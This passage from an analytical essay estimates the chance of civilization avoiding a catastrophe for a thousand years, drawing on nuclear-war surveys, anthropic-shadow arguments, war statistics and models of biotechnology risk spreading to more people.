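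Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, combined the risks from three paths to nuclear war: a crisis that leads directly to it, an accident or false alarm, and a conventional war that turns nuclear. He put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50%, equivalent to a constant risk of at least 1% a year. This matches Hellman's estimate, but the agreement only modestly supports either figure because both men drew on the same short history of crises and false alarms.

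### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the risk. Williams and colleagues collected four earlier surveys before running their own in 2024. The table shows each answer converted to a constant yearly rate.

| Year and group | Event | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat within 50 years | 29% | 0.68% |
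| 1997, 23 non-experts | Same | 30% | 0.71% |
| 2005, 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| 2015, 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War by 2030 | 6.8% | 0.45% |
| 2022, 12 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons reduce world population by at least 10% by 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
| 2022, 88 superforecasters | Same | 4% | 0.05% |
| 2024, 110 nuclear experts | At least ten million deaths by 2045 | 5% | about 0.25% |
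| 2024, 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | about 0.05% |

These rates cover events too different to average. The 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar has the highest rate, partly because it asked about any nuclear attack, even a single terrorist bomb. No such attack happened in the ten years it covered, but there probably wouldn't have been one even if the 20% estimate was right. Williams and colleagues also give a lower figure for the 2015 survey, 5% over 25 years, or about 0.2% a year.

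The 2022 estimates come from the tournament that Clancy used for his forecasts of engineered pandemics. It had 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*. The median superforecaster gave a 1.8% chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050. In 2024, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill ten million people by 2045. The first event would kill roughly eighty times as many people, so it should be less likely. Five extra years and a different group of people might explain some of the difference, but even very good forecasters seem to have trouble telling such small probabilities apart.

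The 2024 survey is the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, and the median participant spent nine hours on its two questionnaires. If the risk stays constant, the median answers imply about an 8% or a 60% chance of a thousand years without a nuclear catastrophe, depending on the group. But half of the participants in each group gave answers outside the middle range shown here.

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
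|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: chance of catastrophe by 2045 | 1% | 5% | 18.5% |
| Implied chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| Superforecasters: chance of catastrophe by 2045 | 0.15% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Implied chance of avoiding one for 1,000 years | 93% | 60% | 31% |

At least a quarter of the experts put the risk no higher than the median superforecaster did. Participants with low estimates mostly cited the record since 1945, deterrence and better safety mechanisms. Some also thought that killing ten million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities, which they considered unlikely. Participants with high estimates pointed to conflicts between nuclear powers, new military technology and weaker arms control.

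Survey participants also said how certain events would change their estimates of the risk. If fighting between Russia and the United States killed 500 people, the median member of both groups would roughly triple their estimate. The median expert saw a 5% chance of such fighting before 2030. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the median estimate, and the median expert saw a 25% chance of one by then. The accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon, which C. P. Snow had feared, would not change the median estimate. About 15% of participants would lower theirs, because they thought an accident might frighten governments into acting.

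Participants considered six policies that governments could adopt without any large change in the international order:

- a secure crisis communications network among all nuclear-armed states
- "failsafe reviews," in which each state looks for ways its weapons could go off by accident or mistake
- ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests
- a treaty to stop producing material for weapons
- an end to the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike
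- limits on the use of AI in nuclear command systems

The median expert thought that all six policies together would halve the risk, and the median superforecaster thought they would reduce it by 42%. The communications network had the largest expected effect of any single policy, a reduction of 25% according to the experts and 15% according to the superforecasters. If the benefits lasted, the full package would raise the implied chance of a thousand years without a nuclear catastrophe from 8% to 28% on the experts' figures, and from 60% to 75% on the superforecasters'. That is a large gain from fairly modest policies, but governments may not adopt them. The median expert gave only a 15% chance that states would act to set up the network within three years, or 25% if a nonprofit group had $500 million to promote it.

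The survey has since become an academic article. Alexander Sorg presented it at a seminar in October 2025, and the summary in Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) gives the same medians. The forecasts date from 2024, before the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired.

Experts and forecasters disagree much more when asked about a specific crisis. In three workshops held in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment gave 36 of them hypothetical crises between the United States and either North Korea, Russia or China. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of escalation from one stage to the next, up to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one scenario involving China, their answers differed by a factor of about 10^20. If that crisis happened once a second, an all-out nuclear war would take 11 seconds on average by one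 participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Some of this spread comes from multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps. A person who sees a 10% chance of escalation at each of five steps gets 1 in 100,000, while someone who sees 1% at each gets 1 in 10 billion. People who gave the lowest estimates probably all meant "practically never." But the Carnegie Endowment also found disagreement about how a war would develop, and no relation between people's fields of expertise and how likely they thought escalation was. Participants tended to agree more about how far a war would go, which matters for deaths on the scale of ten million. In about two thirds of cases, their figures made a war that stopped after an adversary's first nuclear use in the region the most likely outcome, and an attack on an American state the least likely. This supports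 Waltz's view that leaders would pull back after a few explosions, although it is only a forecast.

### How far to trust a long-range forecast

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months, so it isn't obvious that we should prefer their 1% to the experts' 5%. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on longer forecasts. It scores predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 against what had happened 25 years later.

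The forecasters had estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. India, Pakistan and North Korea later did so. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were clearly more accurate than other well-informed people, even over 25 years. When specialists thought a country was more likely than not to go nuclear within a given period, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But specialists in border disputes and secession were no better than anyone else at predicting changes in borders. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they had to answer quickly on a coarse scale, with no option between 0 and 10%. Still, the results are evidence that long-range political forecasting is sometimes possible.

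In 1997 Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The table gives the average answers and the constant yearly risk each implies.

| Period | Proliferation experts | Implied yearly risk | Others | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
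| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The experts' answers are consistent with a steady risk of a little over 0.5% a year. The other respondents gave much higher estimates for short periods, and their estimates rose too slowly over longer periods to fit a steady risk. This matters when extending a short forecast to a thousand years, because people who don't compound risks properly may give ten-year estimates that imply a quite different yearly risk from their hundred-year estimates.

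No one used nuclear weapons in those 25 years, so people who gave a lower probability scored better, whether their reasons were good or bad. The experts therefore scored better than the others, as did people who considered deterrence robust. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. The experts' success in predicting proliferation is a reason to take their views on nuclear war seriously, but their success in predicting peace adds very little.

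### What would narrow the range

Waiting for more years without a nuclear war would take far too long to show how large the risk is. Someone who began undecided between a yearly risk of 0.03% and one of 0.3% would need about 1,100 years without a nuclear war to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1.

Forecasters can provide some evidence sooner. Williams and colleagues included questions that resolve in 2026 and 2030, such as whether Iran acquires nuclear weapons or China invades Taiwan. The outcomes should show which participants are good at predicting events that lead toward a nuclear war, but not whether they know how often such events end in one. The Carnegie Endowment gave each workshop a different set of crises and recommends using the same set next time, so that researchers can tell disagreements between people from differences between scenarios. It also suggests letting participants debate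 their numbers, though some may change their answers only to fit in.

Hellman would focus on how often major crises occur, since at least one has happened and lesser ones are common. He also wants governments to declassify more war games. In 2018 the general in charge of America's nuclear forces described one that ended in global nuclear war. Players may be more reckless than real leaders because their own cities aren't at risk, but many games could show which situations are hardest to control.

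Better records of false alarms would help too, since the American counts that Barrett and colleagues use stop in 1983, but a count alone would not be enough. Suppose the archives showed that ten false alarms had reached leaders in calm periods, instead of one, and that none had led to a launch. Barrett and colleagues' method would then put the average chance of launching on a false alarm at one twelfth instead of one third. But such alarms would also be ten times as common, so the estimated yearly risk would rise from 0.9% to about 2.3%. An optimist would conclude from the same ten alarms that leaders almost never launch by mistake. To decide between these two readings, historians would have to find out what the leaders believed during each alarm and how close they came to ordering a launch.

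## Whether the yearly risk stays constant, and what eighty years of survival show

The median expert's forecast implies an 8% chance of a thousand years without a nuclear catastrophe if the yearly risk stays at about 0.25%. If the risk started there and halved every fifty years, the chance would be about 83%.

| What happens to a starting risk of 0.25% a year | Chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 years |
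|---|---|
| It never falls | 8% |
| It halves every 500 years | 26% |
| It halves every 200 years | 50% |
| It halves every 100 years | 70% |
| It halves every 50 years | 83% |

Even a decline in the yearly risk too slow to notice would greatly improve civilization's chances. If the risk halved every two hundred years, it would fall by only about a quarter over an eighty-year lifetime, but the chance of civilization lasting the millennium would rise from one in twelve to one in two.

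The yearly risks must add up to less than about 0.69 for an even chance of survival, and less than about 0.105 for a 90% chance. If the risk halves every fifty years, the sum is about 0.18, half of it from the first fifty years, and the chance of survival is about 83%. If the risk later went back up to 2% a year for just fifty years, that chance would drop to about 30%.

The sum also shows how little a temporary improvement achieves. Suppose governments removed all nuclear danger for fifty years and then let it return. If the risk would otherwise have stayed at 0.25%, the chance of a safe millennium would rise only from 8% to 9%. If the risk was already halving every fifty years and returned at the level it would have reached anyway, the chance would rise from 83% to 91%. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) criticizes writers who value efforts to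 reduce risk by their effect on cumulative risk instead of the risk in each period. Lowering the risk in one period does not by itself lower it in the others.

### Hellman's case for a constant rate

Hellman knows that the risk has varied. He thinks it peaked during the Cuban missile crisis and was higher than usual during Russia's 2008 war with Georgia and the fighting in Ukraine under way when he wrote in 2020. But nobody can tell when the next such episode will come, so he considers a constant rate for the future "both reasonable and perhaps the only one possible".

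He is right about crises whose timing nobody can predict. Suppose that one year in 66, on average, brings a crisis with a 10% chance of nuclear war, and that each of the remaining years carries a risk of 0.1%. The average risk is 0.25% a year. If the crises come at random, the chance of a thousand years without nuclear war is 8%, the same as with a steady risk of 0.25% a year.

People who can't date the next crisis may still have evidence of a trend. If crises are becoming rarer or leaders are handling them better, the average risk would be lower, but the evidence may also point the other way. Growth models predict a falling risk, but mostly because of technology and safety spending that a world of small steps would lack. A constant rate is a sensible starting point for someone with no evidence either way, but it is an assumption, not a finding about the next thousand years.

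Hellman's argument also leaves open how high the constant rate is, and uncertainty about the rate affects the chance of survival. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 45%, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.01%, and survival is then 90% likely. Using the average yearly risk, about 0.5%, would wrongly give a chance of less than 1%.

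### What 81 quiet years are worth

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The chance of going 81 years without such use is 44% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99% if it is 0.01%. The record therefore favors the lower figure by about 2.2 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be 69% confident in the lower one, and should put the chance of another thousand years without nuclear war at about 63%.

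The world has not become any safer in this example. If the true risk is 1%, it is as high in the eighty-second year as in the first. Only the probability that we live in the dangerous world has changed. This is easy to confuse with the world becoming safer, because the estimated risk falls over time in both cases.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule in the eighteenth century for people who have no idea what the risk is. It starts by treating every possible yearly risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then takes account of the record:

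**Chance of *m* more quiet years after *n* quiet years = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)**

After 81 years without nuclear war, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 82/1,082, or about 8%, of going another thousand without one. This matches the figure from the experts' forecast only by coincidence. The rule puts the risk of nuclear war next year at 1 in 83, or 1.2%, almost five times the experts' rate. If the risk were known to be 1.2% and never changed, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a thousand years would be about 1 in 180,000. The rule gives a much better chance because the true risk might be far lower than 1.2%, and each year without nuclear war would make that more likely.

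Laplace's starting assumption is less neutral than it looks, because before any evidence it gives only one chance in a thousand to a yearly risk below 0.1%, which nearly rules out the optimists' view. Another way to express ignorance is to treat each tenfold range of risk as equally likely, so that a risk between 0.01% and 0.1% is as probable as one between 1% and 10%. The table shows what several starting assumptions imply before and after the 81 quiet years.

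| Starting assumption about the yearly risk | Chance of 1,000 quiet years, ignoring the record | Chance of 1,000 more, given 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Every value from 0 to 100% equally likely (Laplace) | 0.1% | 8% |
| Either 1% or 0.1%, with even odds | 18% | 25% |
| Each factor of ten from 0.01% to 100% equally likely | 20% | 41% |
| Either 1% or 0.01%, with even odds | 45% | 63% |
| Each factor of ten from 0.0001% to 100% equally likely | 46% | 71% |

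Depending on the starting assumption, the same record gives a chance of survival from 8% to 71%. The record raises the chance in every row, so the optimists are right that survival so far counts in their favor. But the choice of starting assumption affects the result more than the record does, and we can't use the record to make that choice.

Counting the years without nuclear war also leaves out the close calls during them. Someone who accepts Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis has a reason to favor the higher risk estimates. The count also covers only nuclear war. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward and the Covid-19 pandemic each killed more than ten million people by most estimates, so the world has not gone 81 years without a catastrophe of that size.

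### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Some researchers think that a record of survival is misleading because only survivors can look at it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, give the example of a supervolcano. Let *P* be the chance that it erupts in a given period, and *Q* the chance that humanity survives an eruption. They take *P* as 50% and *Q* as 10%. Imagine a thousand planets like Earth. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, and on only 50 of these, or 1 in 11, can they find an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, the ratio is:

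**True probability ÷ probability given survival = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q***

As *Q* gets closer to zero, the ratio grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates, based on history, of how likely events are that would certainly have wiped humanity out. They use the term anthropic shadow for the part of the past that nobody could have lived to observe. They note that we could never find traces of a 100-kilometer asteroid that hit Earth within the last million years, however common such asteroids were.

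The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this correction is a mistake. He agrees that if eruptions have a 50% chance in each period, survivors will probably find them in only 1 period in 11. But it does not follow that survivors who find eruptions in 1 period in 11 should believe the chance is 50%, because their own survival is also evidence about that chance.

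Suppose they look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions. Humanity had only about 1 chance in 500,000 of lasting that long if the chance of an eruption in each period was 50%, but about a 15% chance if it was 1 in 11. Long survival is strong evidence for the lower figure. When Thomas's survivors combine this evidence with the eruptions they found, the two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is a fair guide after all. The whole record favors 1 in 11 over 1 in 2 by about 5,000 to 1. How deadly the eruptions are doesn't change this ratio, because the chance of living through two of them is the same either way.

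Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has studied all of Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, while Jack, who lives on Earth, could not. Otherwise they know the same facts, so Thomas thinks they should reach the same estimate. He argues that what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, even if we couldn't easily have had different evidence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, makes a similar argument by splitting the calculation into two factors and showing that a naive argument from bias ignores one of them.

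Thomas also gives the example of tossing a coin a thousand times and getting only tails. Anyone who saw this would conclude that heads were very unlikely, and Thomas sees no reason to conclude otherwise if heads would have been fatal.

Survival is only part of the evidence. A commenter on *Anthropically blind*, another essay against the anthropic shadow, describes a game in which a player repeatedly tosses several coins and dies only if they all come up 1 on the same toss. The player doesn't know at first whether each coin can come up 1. Take two coins that are each either fair or unable to come up 1. A player who has seen each coin come up 1, but on separate tosses, knows that the next toss has a 1 in 4 chance of being fatal, however long the game has gone on. Nuclear safeguards may be similar. If a warning system has failed on one occasion and a commander's restraint on another, a long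 peace is weak evidence that they can't fail together.

Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances without first considering how many observers might have existed, and he expects some philosophers to reject this. Reasoning about the number of observers can give much gloomier results. *Universal Doomsday* (Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin, 2013) argues that people are more likely to find themselves in a young civilization if most civilizations die young. Two of the paper's starting assumptions about the number of threats give a civilization similar odds of lasting, but adjusting for our early position lowers those odds to about 2% under one assumption and about 4 in a million under the other. The results depend too heavily on a guess about the number of threats to settle much.

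For nuclear war, the dispute over the anthropic shadow hardly matters. Ćirković and colleagues deal mainly with natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, but their formula can also be applied to nuclear war. If nuclear war had a 50% chance of happening since 1945, and humanity had a 95% chance of surviving it, the correction factor is only 1.03. Even with a 50% chance of survival, it is 1.5. A war that killed a billion people in 1983 would have left more than three billion to remember it, so the fact that nobody remembers one is ordinary evidence about the risk. The factor would rise to about 50 for a catastrophe that humanity had only a 1% chance of surviving, such as the release of an extremely lethal engineered virus. But people have had the relevant technology for so short a time that we could learn little from the record anyway.

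A much longer record can be far more informative. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, based on the roughly 200,000 years humans have existed. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving that long. Even at that rate, the risk of natural extinction over the next thousand years would be about 7%, and the true figure is probably far lower.

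### The statistics of war

With no record of nuclear wars to count, we can look at the long record of other wars. If very large wars have become less likely since 1945, as Pinker and others believe, that would be some evidence that the risk is falling.

In the mid-twentieth century, the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson claimed that wars begin at random, with the same probability every year. He also claimed that their sizes follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but much more common than a bell curve would suggest. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as now, one of them would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

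In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested both claims against data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found that they fit. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. Among the larger wars, raising the minimum death toll tenfold left about 30% as many wars. He then counted the large wars, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

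| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 alone | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Large wars were about half as frequent after 1939 as before. To see whether this could be chance, Clauset kept the dates on which wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole record. He found a 62% probability of a peace at least as long and as quiet as the postwar one, even though the odds of a war being large never changed in the simulation. He also estimated a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, 16.6 million. At that rate, the world would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding such a war for a thousand years, even without nuclear weapons.

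Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar view from 565 conflicts over two thousand years. Conflicts that killed at least ten million people came 133 years apart on average. If they occur at random, the chance of going 81 years without one is about 54%. When they scaled past deaths up to match today's population, the average interval fell to 52 years, which lowers that chance to about 21%. Cirillo and Taleb say their data neither support nor refute a lasting change. They also warn that an average of past wars underestimates the danger, because the worst possible war has not happened yet.

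*Forecasting* (2020), a long review of forecasting research, goes further, saying that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". It compares belief in the long peace to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The warning is fair, since people chose 1945 as the starting point knowing what came before and after it. But "nothing" is too strong, because a quiet period with a 54% chance of happening in an unchanged world, and a higher chance in a safer one, is weak evidence for the safer world.

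Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, make the same point about Clauset's test, that failing to rule out an unchanged world does not show that the world is unchanged. They suggest another hypothesis, that wars with more than five million battle deaths became extremely rare after 1945, which the data would not rule out either. The two hypotheses have almost opposite consequences for a thousand-year forecast. Spagat and van Weezel also complain that Cirillo and Taleb had refused to let other researchers examine their data, and had never tested for a change at a particular date. Without such a test, a recent change can be missed, just as a coin that became biased for the last 65 of 565 tosses might still look fair overall.

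In their own analysis, Spagat and van Weezel include civil wars and measure deaths per 100,000 people in the world. The First World War killed 499 per 100,000 and the Second killed 781, while the next deadliest, the American Civil War, killed 52. When they divide the data at 1945, the evidence leans toward a decline, but the difference could be due to chance. When they divide it at 1950, the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War fall in the earlier period, and the decline is statistically significant for many sizes of war. For wars as large as the First World War, they still find too little data for a strong conclusion.

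Their result depends on adjusting for population. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist whose objection they report, argued that a war that kills a million people is as much a disaster in a world of nine billion people as in one of five billion. A falling death rate may reflect population growth more than less willingness to go to war. Clauset adds that the adjustment assumes, in effect, that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. Deaths per person correctly measure an individual's danger, but a threshold of ten million deaths is an absolute number, so Braumoeller's absolute measure fits the thousand-year question better.

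The best answer to the sharpshooter objection is to estimate the dates of any changes from the data. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a method that searches for any number of changes in the pattern of war deaths, after testing it on artificial data. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others around the 1830s and 1994. The changes around the world wars appeared even in data not adjusted for population. According to PRIO, Oslo's peace research institute, a group of statisticians in the city took up the problem when Clauset was due to lecture there. They looked for a single change and found 1965 the most likely date.

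This is good evidence that the pattern of war has changed, and it weakens the case for a constant rate, but it doesn't show that the change will last. Fagan and colleagues found about four changes in less than two centuries, and one of them began the most violent period in the record. If changes continued at that pace, there would be about twenty more in the next thousand years, and some would probably be for the worse.

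### How much more record it would take

Clauset calculated that the postwar pattern would have to continue for about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. The wait would have been only a few decades shorter if there had been no large wars after 2003, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has already broken that condition. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he said that a model with information about who fights, where and why might need less time. Spagat and van Weezel likewise think that peace treaties, international institutions and changes in human rights are legitimate evidence, and that a list of wars is not enough evidence on its own.

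The wait is longer for nuclear war. Someone who began with even odds between a yearly risk of 1% and one of 0.01% would need about 220 more quiet years to favor the lower figure by 20 to 1. Telling whether the risk is falling is harder still. If a yearly risk of 0.25% halved every fifty years, a hundred quiet years would be only about 1.12 times as likely as if the risk stayed constant. With no other evidence, it would take almost 1,300 quiet years to favor the falling risk by 20 to 1.

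A single nuclear war would be much more informative than a century of peace. The odds are now 2.2 to 1 in favor of a yearly risk of 0.01% over one of 1%. If a war broke out next year, they would shift to about 45 to 1 in favor of 1%.

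## What happens when unchanged technology spreads to more people

The yearly risk can rise even if nobody invents anything new. Methods get cheaper, equipment reaches the second-hand market, and more people learn to use it. Nuclear weapons have spread to only nine states in 81 years, mainly because the material for a bomb is hard to produce. Biotechnology has no equally obvious obstacle, and people have good reasons to spread it, since the same skills produce vaccines and cancer treatments. A world that advances only in small steps could have much the same biotechnology in 2300 as it has today, but many more people able to misuse it.

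### Counting the people who could do it

Suppose that *N* actors are each able to cause a catastrophe. They may be governments, small groups or individuals. Each has a probability *q* of causing one in a given year, on purpose or by accident. If they act independently and the total is small:

**Yearly risk ≈ *N* × *q***

| Capable actors | Yearly risk if *q* is 1 in a million | Chance of 1,000 safe years | Yearly risk if *q* is 1 in 100 million | Chance of 1,000 safe years |
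|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 37% | 0.001% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 1% | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 100,000 | about 10% | practically none | 0.1% | 37% |
| 1 million | 63% | practically none | 1% | under 0.01% |

If *q* is one in a million, 1,000 capable actors produce a risk of 0.1% a year. With 100,000, the risk is about 10% a year, and civilization has an even chance of lasting seven years.

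*Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad 2023) quotes a common version of this argument, in which the pool of people that might include someone with "omnicidal tendencies" grows thousands or millions of times larger. A larger pool is dangerous only if some people in it are both able and willing to cause a catastrophe, which we can roughly check against the past. If the risk were 10% a year, the chance of going thirty years without a catastrophic biological attack would be only about 4%, and the world has just done so. Either far fewer than 100,000 people could have carried one out, or *q* is well below one in a million. As with nuclear war, a few decades without a catastrophe rule out only the highest estimates of the risk.

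### Sotos's model

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, used this reasoning in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) to estimate how long technical civilizations last, on Earth or elsewhere. He calculates a median lifetime of about 0.7 ÷ (*N* × *q*) years, where *N* is the number of people who can end civilization and *q* is the probability that each does so in a given year. For a median of a thousand years, *N* × *q* can't exceed about 0.0007. Sotos counts only two such people today, the leaders of the United States and Russia, so *q* could be up to 0.035% for each.

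To see how large *N* might become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for work on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.6 million authors, of whom almost 180,000 had written at least five articles. He thinks some future discovery might make their skills dangerous, though he doesn't think they could end civilization now. If 10,000 people gained that ability and each had a one in ten million chance of using it in a given year, civilization's median lifetime would be about 700 years. If hospitals one day employed a million people to design viruses as treatments, that yearly chance would have to be below one in a billion to keep the risk over ten years to 1%. He suspects human nature makes that impossible.

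These lifetimes shorten as *N*, the number of capable people, grows. Suppose the risk starts at 0.01% a year, which would leave a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years if it stayed constant. If *N* grew by 1% a year, the chance of survival would fall to one half after about 425 years. If *N* grew by only 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be 84%. Survival therefore depends as much on how slowly the skills spread as on how slowly technology advances.

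Sotos's arithmetic is sound, but he has no data on *q*, and his author counts are little help in estimating *N*. His prediction that civilization will probably last "decades to centuries" follows from values he chose. He also assumes that no attack fails, that the first one ends civilization, and that *N* and *q* stay constant. He claims that allowing *q* to vary would only make the outlook worse. That is true if some people are known to be more dangerous than others, but not if we're unsure how dangerous people are in general. In that case, as with nuclear war, the chance of long survival is higher than we would calculate from the average risk.

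Sotos extended a 2013 model by J. Cooper, in which each of ten billion people has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population. On average, humanity took 8,000 years to fall below 4,000 people. But at that rate there would be about a thousand attacks in the first year, so civilization would collapse almost at once, even though the species could survive for thousands of years.

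### Copycats and defenders

Real attackers don't act independently. Terrorism comes in waves, as Righetti (2025) notes in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research organization GovAI. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and half of the attackers had no connection to a group.

Imitation can make a thousand safe years either more or less likely. If catastrophic attacks were independent and averaged one per thousand years, the chance of having none in that time would be 37%. If imitation grouped them into bursts of five, there would be an average of one burst per five thousand years, and the chance of having none in a thousand years would be about 82%. But this holds only if the average number of attacks stays the same. A failed attack that made the news might inspire people who would otherwise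 never have tried, which would raise *q* for everyone.

Defenses also improve. In Sotos's model, a defense that reliably stops an attack lowers *N* by the number of people who depended on that attack. He doubts that defenders can keep up, because each new kind of attack may need its own remedy. Scientists would have to develop and test it, factories might have to make billions of doses before the disease took hold, and leaders would have to decide in time to use it.

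These are good reasons to worry about rapid discovery, but if technology advanced in small steps, new kinds of attack would also appear slowly, and defenders would have centuries to work on the old ones. If *N* doubled every fifty years and better defenses halved *q* over the same period, the risk would stay level. Governments might not use the time well, given how little Britain and the United States spent after Covid-19 on preparing for the next pandemic.

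### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than care, and points out that we can't uninvent a technology.

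Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Suppose that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had found that anyone could set one off with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and others would have made the discovery anyway. Governments might have tried to confiscate all glass, but Bostrom expects that many cities would still have been destroyed. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about 8,000 people today. Human nature would be the same as in the real world, where *N* has stayed small because bombs are hard to make.

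The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
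- People and states have many different motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop of more than 50% in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

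A world that grows no wiser would probably stay in the semi-anarchic condition. But the hypothesis concerns what happens if invention continues, and a world that advances in small steps would produce new technologies slowly. It therefore gives less reason to fear a slow world than a fast one, unless a moderately harmful technology can become devastating as it spreads. Bostrom allows for something like this, since a dangerous technology may at first need specialists and rare equipment, then become easy enough for an average person to use. If five people with some skill could, in a year, make a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Nobody has shown that existing biotechnology makes this possible.

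Bostrom also argues that reducing the number of murderous people would help surprisingly little. We don't know whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could be anything from one to thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers might therefore cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. But if a known technology carries a small yearly risk, halving that risk can greatly improve the odds of avoiding disaster for a thousand years. A cut from 0.1% to 0.05% raises those odds from 37% to 61%, while a cut from 10% to 5% still leaves almost no chance.

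### Recipes for ruin and the objections

The physicist Michael Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable ways to cause immense destruction. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust. Fire would be unknown there, and the idea would seem absurd until the inhabitants learned enough chemistry. Then one of them could burn the whole surface. Our world might have a similar unsuspected weakness, although a civilization that learned slowly would probably take longer to find it.

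Nielsen first thought that only the laws of physics and the level of technology determined whether recipes for ruin exist, but he later decided that the rest of the world matters too. For instance, whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems can fight it, so vaccination can stop a recipe for ruin from working. He also describes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governments get no better at controlling people.

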